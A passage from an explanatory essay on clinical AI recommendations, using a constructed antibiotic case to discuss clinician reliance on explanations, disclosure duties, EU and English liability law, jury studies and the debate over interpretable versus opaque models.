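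In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians think aloud as they decided how to treat sepsis, given real patients' records and recommendations from the AI Clinician. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the AI but had no apparent effect on how often they agreed with it. Some ignored the recommendations throughout, some accepted part of every one, and some accepted or rejected each one as a whole. Others negotiated, for example by accepting one part and changing or delaying another. The woman's clinician would be in this last group if he accepted the software's choice of drug but reduced the dose.

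Jackson and colleagues' review covers 45 studies, 13 of which measured whether explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Explanations improved performance in five, had no effect in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings and only three concerned prescribing, so an investigator could not take a rate from the review and apply it directly to the woman's clinician.

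Citations pose a similar problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone and then with a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

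The numbers are small, and the supportive-looking citations were not randomly assigned, so physicians who were already unsure may have read the sources more generously. But the pattern makes sense, and it would weaken the criticism that the woman's clinician should have checked the guideline. If he had looked it up and read only the passage that was in the prompt, he would have had another reason to prescribe A.

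### What explanations are good for

Clinicians do want explanations. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care. The researchers showed them alerts about patients about to deteriorate, each with two lists of the three main factors behind it, produced by different methods. In one case, the vital sign that had triggered the alarm was first on one list and missing from the other. Such conflicts did not greatly concern the clinicians as long as the alerts were accurate. They valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations and when first deciding whether to trust a tool, and less once they knew it well.

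That is a sensible attitude to an alert, because a nurse who hears that a patient is getting worse can go and look. It gives little protection when the software is wrong, and Rahman and colleagues used only cases in which it was right. If two contradictory lists of factors serve a clinician equally well, the clinician may be getting little from either. The reader of a SHAP list also has to know what the entries mean. A list of scan measurements may make sense to a specialist who reads scans but not to the doctor who has to choose the treatment.

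Explanations can still help clinicians accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected, as two of the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review found. A trainee who reads that kidney function affects the choice of antibiotic has learned something true about medicine, even if kidney function had no effect on this recommendation. An explanation can also expose a wrong input. If the screen gave "normal kidney function" as a reason for A, a clinician who knew the woman would see at once that the software had the wrong information.

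Some warnings do seem to help doctors resist errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI. They evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, calculated from the assessments of three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings directed attention to the doubtful cases, which an explanation attached to every recommendation can't do. But they would probably not have saved the woman, because the three other models would have had the same incomplete record, which contained no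 reason to reject A.

### Could the clinician have caught the error?

A hospital or vendor may argue that the clinician saw the software's reasons and so could have caught the error. That follows only if the reasons contained a sign of the error, the clinician had the knowledge and time to recognise it, and clinicians in his position usually recognise such signs. The experiments cast doubt on whether clinicians usually recognise them, even when they are present, as they were in Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps.

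The sign was absent in the woman's case. The reason shown on the screen was her reduced kidney function, which the clinician could have verified without learning about the earlier antibiotic. Such a sensible reason may even have made the question seem settled and discouraged him from asking about anything else.

The argument would be much stronger if the screen had shown "recent antibiotics: none", because he could then have checked this with the patient and could fairly be asked why he didn't. The grey line "antibiotic history unavailable" would have been better still, provided it was visible without scrolling. A plain list of the inputs would have served the same purpose.

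The clinician may still have made a mistake. Doctors should ask about recent antibiotics before they prescribe one, whatever the software displays, and if he didn't ask, the investigator can criticise him for that. The criticism would be just as valid if the clinic had no software, because it concerns how he took the woman's history. If he did ask, and she had forgotten the earlier course or thought it was a different kind of drug, it is hard to see what he should have done differently with the information he had.

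A hospital could test whether the displayed reason discourages clinicians from asking about recent antibiotics. It could give the case, without the outcome, to 40 clinicians who have never heard of it, have a colleague play the patient, and show the reason to a random half of them. Suppose 9 of the 20 who see only the recommendation ask about recent antibiotics, and 3 of the 20 who also see the reason do. That difference could still be chance, so the hospital would want to repeat the test with more people. Even so, 28 of the 40 would have missed the same question, which would make it hard to blame the failure on one careless clinician.

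## What the patient is told and who is liable

The woman and her family will want an explanation long before an engineer has finished replaying the case. If the clinic is in England, it must by law start giving them one before the cause is known.

### The duty of candour

The duty of candour comes from Regulation 20 of the Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014, which binds organisations that provide care. It applies after a "notifiable safety incident", roughly an unintended or unexpected event in a patient's care that has caused, or could cause, death or serious harm. As soon as it reasonably can, the organisation must tell the patient in person, give a truthful account of all the facts it knows so far, say what further enquiries it thinks appropriate, and apologise. It must then put this in writing and add the results of its enquiries when it has them.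 Failing to notify the patient is a criminal offence.

So the clinic can't wait until it knows why A failed. In the first conversation it might say only that A has not worked, that its software had recommended A, that her record didn't list an earlier antibiotic, and that an engineer will check whether the gap changed the recommendation. Although the regulation doesn't mention software, the recommendation is one of the facts of the incident, and the clinic would find it hard to justify leaving it out.

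It is less obvious that there was an incident at all. The Care Quality Commission, which enforces the regulation, advises that "unintended or unexpected" refers to what happened during the care and not to the harm. If A was a sound choice and she was one of the 20 patients in 100 for whom it fails, nothing in her care was unintended. A missing prescription that changed the choice of drug would probably qualify as unintended, but a clinic that never replays the case could sincerely conclude that it has nothing to disclose. Doctors also have a professional duty to be open with patients when something goes wrong, whether or not the regulation applies.

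Under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology in England and Wales is not by itself an admission of negligence, though clinics sometimes worry that apologising will lose them a lawsuit. The patient's lawyer can still use any facts the clinic discloses when it apologises.

### Opacity and candour

Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, argue that some AI systems make this duty very hard to fulfil. They imagine a 58-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department tired and mildly confused. Software rates her risk of sepsis as low, senior doctors see other patients first, and hours later she goes into septic shock. It turns out she takes a beta-blocker, which slows the heart, and the model gives a lot of weight to a fast pulse. Nobody can determine why the software gave so little weight to her confusion, and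 the vendor refuses to disclose how the model works.

They accept that doctors often don't know why a patient got worse, but they are troubled by "structural opacity", where a system's design prevents anyone from finding out how it reached its output. They conclude that using such a system in high-risk care is presumptively wrong if it will foreseeably leave clinicians unable to justify their decisions to patients. In their view, a meaningful explanation consists of the main patient characteristics behind the output, the clinical reasoning in medical terms, and the model's known limits or error rates for similar patients.

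The example doesn't fully support the conclusion. An engineer could rerun the case with a faster pulse, and again without the patient's confusion, and see how the risk score changed. If the score jumped with the faster pulse, the doctors could tell the family that a heart drug had hidden a warning sign from the software. They wouldn't need to know anything about the model's design. The obstacle is the vendor's refusal to cooperate, a business decision that a law or a contract could reverse.

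The second part of their definition is also risky. A prediction model may have no clinical reasoning to report, so a vendor required to supply it will be tempted to write something plausible. Ibrahim and Hudson themselves warn that SHAP and LIME explanations can be unstable or fail to reflect how the model works. Error rates for similar patients would be more useful to a family, and a hospital can check them.

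They also consider the objection that doctors' own reasoning is partly hidden, and reply that doctors can testify and reflect on what they did. But doctors also misremember, especially once they know the outcome. An engineer can rerun a stored model repeatedly with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a doctor.

Their argument is strongest when the logs are gone or the vendor won't allow a replay. The clinic can still comply with Regulation 20 by telling the patient that it doesn't know whether the missing fact changed the advice. But she then gets a worse explanation than she could have had, because of choices other people made before she fell ill.

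### A truthful explanation for the constructed case

Suppose the engineer has finished the replays, the hospital has tested the bacteria, and the clinician left the short note described earlier. The clinic could write:

> We are very sorry that you became so ill after the treatment we gave you. Another clinic gave you a related antibiotic two weeks before you saw us, but your record here did not show it. Your doctor asked about recent antibiotics and noted that you had taken none. Many people find it hard to remember the names and dates of their medicines. Your doctor was already leaning towards antibiotic A. Our software, which had the same incomplete record, gave A an 80% chance of working and antibiotic B a 70% chance. When we ran it again with the earlier antibiotic included, B had the better chance. The hospital found that the bacteria in your lungs resist A. That resistance is probably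 why A failed, and the earlier antibiotic may well have contributed to the resistance. B would probably have worked. We estimate that it would have cured at least 60 of every 100 patients in your position, but we cannot tell whether you would have been one of them. We lowered your dose of A to protect your kidneys, and we do not know whether a full dose would have helped. We are still finding out why the other clinic's prescription did not reach us, and we will write to you again when we have an answer.

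Every statement in the first group comes from a record, a laboratory result or a replay. The figure of 60 in 100 is the lower bound from the earlier example. The clinic should give the figure only if a trial in similar patients supports it, and should otherwise say only "probably".

The letter doesn't list the factors behind the 80%, because the list would describe how the software handled an incomplete record and tell her very little about her illness. If the clinic had used a language model, the letter should also leave out the model's stated rationale unless a replay had confirmed it. In the earlier example, the explanation "The computer chose A because of your kidneys" would have been easy to understand but false.

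The clinic could also write "A was the recommended treatment, but no antibiotic works for everyone." Both halves of that sentence are true, but it would mislead her because it presents the failure as ordinary bad luck and doesn't mention the missing prescription.

Ideally, she would have been told about the software before she received the letter. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a student note in the *Michigan Law Review*, proposes that US doctors should have to tell patients when AI plays a meaningful part in a decision about diagnosis or treatment, though they would not have to explain how it works. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) suggests that under English law a doctor may have to warn a patient who belongs to a group for which the software is known to be less reliable. Such a duty would not have helped here, even if the vendor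 had published poor results for patients who had recently taken antibiotics, because nobody at the clinic knew that she was one of them.

### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

If the clinic were in the EU, the woman might also have a right to an explanation. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the details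 were trade secrets, it had to show them to the court or the data protection authority, which would decide how much she could see.

The court suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by telling a person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. An example of such a counterfactual explanation is "If your record had included the earlier antibiotic, the software would have recommended B."

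However, the right is tied to Article 22, which covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The woman's clinician made the decision himself. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in December 2023, the court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on it. A patient could therefore argue that a recommendation counts as one if the clinic's doctors accept nearly all the recommendations they receive. The clinic would reply that its doctors make their own judgments, but this may be harder to argue if it also defends the prescription by pointing to the software.

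She has a simpler option that doesn't depend on Article 22. Article 15 also gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. In October 2023 the court held that a patient who suspected mistakes in his dental treatment could have a first copy of his records free of charge, without giving a reason. By the same logic, the woman could ask for the inputs the software held about her and the scores it produced, if the clinic still has them. She would then see that the antibiotic field was empty.

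Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, even if a human made the decision. But it covers only the systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Software that recommends treatments usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, and Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only for that reason. Annex III does include software that sorts patients by urgency in emergency care. So the sepsis patient in Ibrahim and Hudson's example would have this right if she lived in the EU, but the woman with the lung infection would not.

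An amendment that took effect in July 2026 also postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 relies on the Annex III list, so patients will probably get little use from it before 2 December 2027.

### Breach of duty

A patient who wants compensation usually has to prove negligence. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and that the breach caused her harm. In English law she has to prove breach and causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each was more likely than not.

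English courts use tests from two cases to decide whether a doctor has breached the duty of care. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) adds that the opinion must stand up to logical scrutiny. Berz, who writes about AI in diagnosis, applies these tests to doctors who use it. A doctor who follows a system endorsed by a body such as NICE, which assesses treatments and technologies for the National Health Service, is at first sight acting reasonably. He still has to respect the system's stated limits and consider what he can see for himself. A doctor who rejects an endorsed system's advice should be able to give a clinical reason, but Berz argues that he doesn't have to obey a system merely because it is more accurate than doctors on average, since it may not be more accurate than this doctor,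 or for this patient.

She also suggests that a doctor could be liable for ignoring a heat map that contradicts the software's diagnosis. Courts should be wary of that, because in the chest X-ray study described earlier, the heat maps usually missed a pacemaker or tube even though the model was very good at detecting one. A doctor who investigated every such conflict would mostly be investigating faults in the map.

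The woman's clinician seems fairly safe from liability if his note is accurate, because he asked the right question and chose a drug other doctors would have chosen on the same facts. If he never asked, she has a good argument that he breached his duty of care.

### Causation and "more likely than not"

Suppose she proves that a breach led to her being given A instead of B. Among all patients for whom A failed, the probability that B would have worked was between 0% and 100%. That range can't prove causation, because the true value may be above or below 50%. For patients who had recently taken a related antibiotic, the range was 60% to 100%, all above 50%, so she should succeed if the court accepts the figures and is willing to apply them to her.

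Judges don't always accept such figures. Berz describes a long-standing reluctance to infer the cause of one person's illness from statistics about a population. But English courts have sometimes asked whether the defendant's conduct at least doubled the risk. A doubled risk is essentially where the lower bound passes 50%.

In *XYZ v Schering* (2002), women claimed that newer contraceptive pills had given them blood clots. The judge found that the newer pills carried about 1.7 times the risk of the older ones, and the women lost. By the lower-bound formula, the probability that a woman with a clot would have avoided it on the older pill was at least (1.7 − 1) / 1.7, or 41%, and it could have been well over half. The women had failed to prove their case, but the statistics didn't show that the pills were probably harmless to them.

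The woman's claim would be stronger with evidence about her own infection. Hospital laboratories often test bacteria against several drugs at once. If her bacteria resisted A but not B, the probability that B would have worked is likely to be near the top of the range, and a judge may find her test result easier to accept than a clinical trial in other people.

The comparison also has to match the breach. If the clinician's mistake was failing to ask about antibiotics, the patient must show what would have happened if he had asked. She would have had to remember the earlier course, he would have had to switch to B, and B would have had to work. Suppose the chances of these are 80%, 90% and 60%. Each is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 43%. (If B was certain to work, it would be 72%.) A judge who decides each step separately, and treats it as certain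 once proved, would find in her favour, but one who considers the whole chain might not. Legal scholars have argued about this for decades. English courts generally treat a past fact as certain once it is more likely than not, which favours the first approach.

The same rule makes damages all or nothing. In *Hotson* (1987), a hospital was slow to diagnose a boy's injured hip. The trial judge found that prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding permanent disability, and awarded a quarter of the damages. The House of Lords, then the highest court, overturned that part of the award. Some US states do compensate patients for losing a chance of a better result, so a patient there whose chances with B were well below 50% might still receive some damages.

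### Opacity and missing records

An opaque model makes some claims much harder to prove than others. A claim against the clinician depends mainly on what they knew, what they asked and what other doctors would have done, and the patient can prove these without seeing inside the model. The clinic is generally liable for its employees' negligence and may also have been careless itself, for instance if it ignored a warning from the vendor or failed to install an update. Contracts, emails and logs would show such carelessness. A negligence claim against the developer is the hardest to prove, because the patient has to show what was wrong with the software and that reasonable care would have prevented it.

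Lawyers sometimes argue that an accident is itself evidence of negligence, as when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. Berz doubts that this argument will often work for AI, because even a good system makes mistakes.

Missing records may help the patient more. In *Keefe*, which Berz discusses, an employer had failed to carry out the noise measurements that the law required, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more generously and was sceptical of the employer's. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, by contrast, a missing call log did not justify an inference against the defendant, because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz concludes that courts could apply the same reasoning to AI. The outcome would depend largely on whether the defendant had a duty to keep the missing material and whether that duty was meant to cover the fact in dispute.

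If the clinic deleted software inputs that it should have kept, a court might readily accept that the antibiotic field was blank and that a complete record would have changed the recommendation. But the court would have no good reason to infer that B would have cured her, because the deleted data had no bearing on that. If the vendor held the only copy and it disappeared, punishing the clinic for the loss would be unfair unless the clinic should have insisted on having its own.

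### Product liability under Directive 2024/2853

A new EU law on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, makes claims against developers easier. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused her injury. She doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless.

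Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present it in a form that people can understand. Then there are several presumptions:

- The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
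- The court presumes causation if the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, causation or both, provided the patient shows that what she alleges is likely.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. According to the recitals, a patient making a claim about AI doesn't need to explain the system's particular characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult.

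The woman could argue that the software was defective because it treated an empty antibiotic field as "none" without a clear warning. Her record, the screen and the laboratory report would probably make this argument plausible. If the developer refused to reveal how the software handled blanks, the court would presume a defect. The developer could still contest causation by arguing that a warning would have changed nothing, because the clinician had already asked and received the wrong answer. This defence might well defeat her claim, even with every presumption available to her.

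A language model's developer might also argue that a chatbot's recommendation is mere information, which the new directive's recitals exclude. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), a reader had a toxic skin reaction after a newspaper advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The developer's argument seems weak, because the directive covers the software that produced the text, but courts will have to settle it.

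The directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older software remains under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable disclosure duties or presumptions. Member states have until the same date to pass laws implementing the new directive, and Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025. If a state misses the deadline, a patient there can't normally rely on the directive itself against a private company, although judges should interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

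None of this applies to a negligence claim against a clinician. The Commission withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in such cases. Berz argues that courts could still draw inferences in a patient's favour and cites *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), about a man who developed multiple sclerosis after a hepatitis B vaccination. In that case, the Court of Justice allowed judges to infer causation from strong circumstantial evidence, but it rejected any rule that would make this automatic.

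### Jury studies

In the United States, lay jurors often decide whether a doctor was negligent. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues that appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. It concerns diagnosis. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public considered two hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists, one who had missed a brain bleed and one who had missed an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied what participants heard about AI. In the brain bleed case, these were some of the results:

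| What participants heard | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and they heard how often its "all clear" results are wrong | about a third |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the chest case, where the patient died of lung cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient's family when the AI had detected the cancer. Bettelheim reports that participants ruled against the radiologist less often when they learned the AI's error rate.

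Error rates matter because jurors see a biased selection of cases. A radiologist who correctly ignores a false alarm never ends up in court over it. If 90 of every 100 alarms are false, ignoring one may have been reasonable, even if the alarm in the jury's case was correct. However, these participants answered a questionnaire alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together.

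Unlike these radiologists, the woman's clinician accepted the AI's advice, which concerned treatment and turned out badly. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied a closer case in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. They asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment recommendation. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed medical experts strongly influence the outcome of malpractice cases.

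Participants read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, her doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and she came to harm. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision:

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public | German public | German physicians |
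|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper gives the German physicians' third rating as 60.07, evidently a misprint, but the reported differences imply about 6.1.)

All three groups judged a doctor more favourably for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it. When the advice was non-standard, they rated accepting and rejecting it similarly. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability law need not deter doctors from using AI, even when it recommends unusual treatment. This conclusion is less certain for the German physicians, because only 248 remained in the analysis. Their results are compatible with a gap of up to 0.67 points between accepting and rejecting non-standard advice, which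 is almost as large as the gap for standard advice.

If A is a standard treatment for lung infections, the woman's clinician is in the most favourable row of the table. But participants had to assume that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, so the experiment tested only their views on breach. Its results can't be used to predict how a court would deal with a range of 0% to 100%.

### Who should pay

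The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to move much of the liability away from doctors. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that on 13 October 2026 the AMA published guidance on AI systems that perform clinical functions. The AMA recommends assigning accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Later that month, it released a framework on liability. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms that can make a hospital cover a vendor's losses.

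The association went further on 9 November. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, it will campaign for laws that protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice, and for vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the association also wants protection for doctors who use a tool as intended. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the association wants that organisation to be held responsible for harmful errors. It also wants AI companies to be required to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations.

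One of the association's examples is a system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the doctor may be unable to check. The woman's clinician was in almost exactly that position, and the association makes a good case for protecting him. Its proposals are harder to defend for a doctor who could have discovered the problem by asking one question. Negligence law already protects doctors who take reasonable care, so a broad shield from liability would mainly help careful doctors whom jurors would misjudge and careless doctors. How many careless doctors it covered would depend on how "as intended" was defined.

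Hospitals generally agree that developers and vendors should be responsible for monitoring how AI systems perform, Bettelheim reports, because faults are hard to find in such opaque systems. The association goes further and would sometimes hold the hospitals themselves liable. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, has urged the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that are out of proportion to a product's risk. Its comments concern regulation and do not address who should compensate an injured patient.

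### The cases so far

Courts have decided few cases that would settle these arguments. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case that reached Alabama's supreme court, over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software's developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A patient would have had little chance to read that agreement, let alone negotiate it. In the EU, a developer could not use such a term to exclude its liability to an injured patient under Directive 2024/2853, though it could still argue that its instructions made the product reasonably safe.

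Martin Hilbert, a University of California, Davis professor who studies the role of algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are now concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. That may be the general direction, but the Alabama case went the other way, and experts on radiology malpractice still see few established precedents. The TruDi lawsuits may set one, but so far their main rulings have been about documents.

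## Choosing systems whose failures can be explained

The clinic could explain much of why the woman's treatment failed because it had kept the software's inputs, the vendor still had the version it had used, and the clinician had written a note. A hospital choosing software has to decide in advance what to require so that it can explain failures too. Some writers think it should reject any model whose workings people can't understand. Others care more about proof that the model works. Still others want reasons with every recommendation, or think it's enough that clinicians can justify their own decisions.

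### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against attaching explanations to opaque models when the stakes are high. She reasons that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some people. Even when it gives the same answer as the model, it may use different inputs.

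One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. It can draw on more than 100 pieces of information, and a clerical error in one of them can change a person's score without anybody noticing. The woman's blank antibiotic field is the same kind of error.

She proposes a milder rule than her title suggests, which is that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, she suggests requiring anyone who offers an opaque model to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. A hospital could include that requirement in its next tender.

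Blackman and Veerapen reply that interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so requiring interpretability can lower the accuracy of the best possible model or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. This is correct for the best possible models, but a hospital has to choose among models that developers have built from limited data. A flexible model can learn patterns in its training records that don't hold elsewhere. Blackman and Veerapen answer that developers already guard against this by testing on records they held back from training. That helps less if the held-back records come from the same hospitals, because they contain the same patterns.

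### London and Ghassemi on proof that the model works

The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque models in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that medical theories about why a treatment works have often been wrong, so careful testing is a better guide than a satisfying explanation. In his view, choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand means accepting avoidable illness and death.

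In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that attributions and heat maps can help developers look for faults but can't justify a decision about one patient. They would rather see thorough validation, including at hospitals that had no part in building the model.

The best reply is that an AI model's validation results carry over poorly to new hospitals. Blackman and Veerapen quote an example from Thailand, where a model for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital made many of the photographs unusable. Drug trial results usually carry over better. Blackman and Veerapen respond that the Thai failure was a fault in the model and its training data, which a hospital can find by asking how the developer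 built and tested the model. They add that an explanation doesn't make a model generalise any better.

Both sides also cite a famous example about pneumonia. A model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. Supporters of interpretable models point out that patients could have died if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home. London replies that the model correctly predicted outcomes under normal care, and that even a simple program would have learned how dangerous asthma is if it had been given information about each patient's treatment.

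London is right about the cause, which is the same one that made antibiotic A look ten points better than B. But the researchers found the problem because they could read one of their models. The asthma rule would have improved the model's score on an ordinary accuracy test, since the asthmatic patients in the test records also survived. The woman's software could pass such a test too, even if its forecasts were far too high for patients with an unrecorded antibiotic. The hospital should test that group separately, as London could fairly say, but it can do so only if someone thinks of the group first.

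### Amann on consent and disagreement

Julia Amann and colleagues argued in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020) that leaving explainability out of clinical decision support threatens core values of medicine. Patients need to understand how a recommendation arose before they can consent to it, and doctors who disagree with the software need to know the reasons for its recommendation, because either the doctor or the software may be wrong.

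Blackman and Veerapen doubt the argument about consent. Doctors treat many conditions of unknown cause, and they sometimes reach a diagnosis only by ruling out everything else. Nobody thinks this makes a patient's consent invalid, so Blackman and Veerapen suspect that critics hold AI to a stricter standard. For treatment recommendations, they also argue that a clinician with other relevant knowledge can combine it with the software's advice and explain the resulting plan to the patient, while a clinician without such knowledge couldn't judge the software's explanation anyway.

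The dilemma leaves out the possibility, important in the woman's case, that her clinician can't judge how a model weighs 48 variables but can see at a glance that one of them is wrong. Checking an input requires knowledge of the patient rather than of the model. That supports a modest version of Amann's position, in which the software must show the patient information it relies on.

Amann and a different group of colleagues were more cautious in *To explain or not to explain?* (2022), which examined software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. They concluded that the value of an explanation depends on, among other things, who uses the system, its role in the decision, and how well the explainable version has been validated. For example, a dispatcher who has only seconds to act can make little use of a list of reasons.

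### Justifying the decision without explaining the model

*Explaining decisions without explainability* (McCradden and Stedman, 2024) starts from what the law requires of doctors. A decision has to be reasonable given everything the clinician could have known at the time, and it can be reasonable even if the patient does badly. An AI system's output is one piece of evidence among many.

They imagine two patients for whom software gives the same forecast of being ready to leave hospital. One lives nearby and has good insurance, while the other lives in the countryside, is under-insured and tends not to seek help. If the forecast is wrong, the second patient is in much more danger, so a careful doctor might discharge only the first. The doctor can justify that to a court without knowing how the model works. They also suggest considering, when a doctor asks ChatGPT about a difficult diagnosis,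 whether a similar doctor without ChatGPT would have thought the resulting decision reasonable. In either case the doctor should write down the reasons.

This seems right about the clinician. The note in the woman's file would protect them whatever the software had done. But the hospital still couldn't say why the software recommended A, and the next patient with a blank field would face the same fault. McCradden and Stedman also confine their argument to explanations added to an opaque model afterwards. They cite Rudin when criticizing these explanations, and nothing in their position counts against an interpretable model.

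So the disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. A hospital can require both proof of accuracy and a record of the clinician's reasons, and it can prefer an interpretable model where one performs as well. It has to choose between accuracy and interpretability only when the interpretable model performs clearly worse.

### What each design leaves unexplained

A point score such as CURB-65 is the easiest design to check. An additive model is a more flexible relative. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

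log-odds of success = b + f₁(age) + f₂(kidney function) + f₃(recent antibiotics) + …

Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs. Suppose the woman's software had worked this way. Her forecast on A might have looked like this:

| Input | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.60 |
| Age 67 | −0.10 |
| Reduced kidney function | −0.11 |
| Recent related antibiotic: none or blank | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.39, or 80%** |

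The model's full table would also show that the entry "yes" contributes −1.39, which brings the total to 0 and the forecast to 50%. A pharmacist reading that table before the hospital bought the software could have seen that recent antibiotics matter more than anything else in it and that the model counts a blank in the patient's favor.

The table would not show whether the −1.39 reflects the drug or the kind of patient doctors gave it to. When two inputs rise and fall together, as creatinine and urea do, the model may divide their combined contribution between them arbitrarily. As with any other model, a fact that isn't an input won't appear in the explanation. A model with several hundred curves would be too large to interpret in practice.

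**Concept models** are meant to bring some of this clarity to images. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described the standard version in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their network estimated ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, from a knee X-ray, then graded the arthritis from those findings alone. It was about as accurate as an ordinary network. A doctor could also correct a misjudged finding and get a new grade. Correcting two findings cut the typical error by roughly a quarter.

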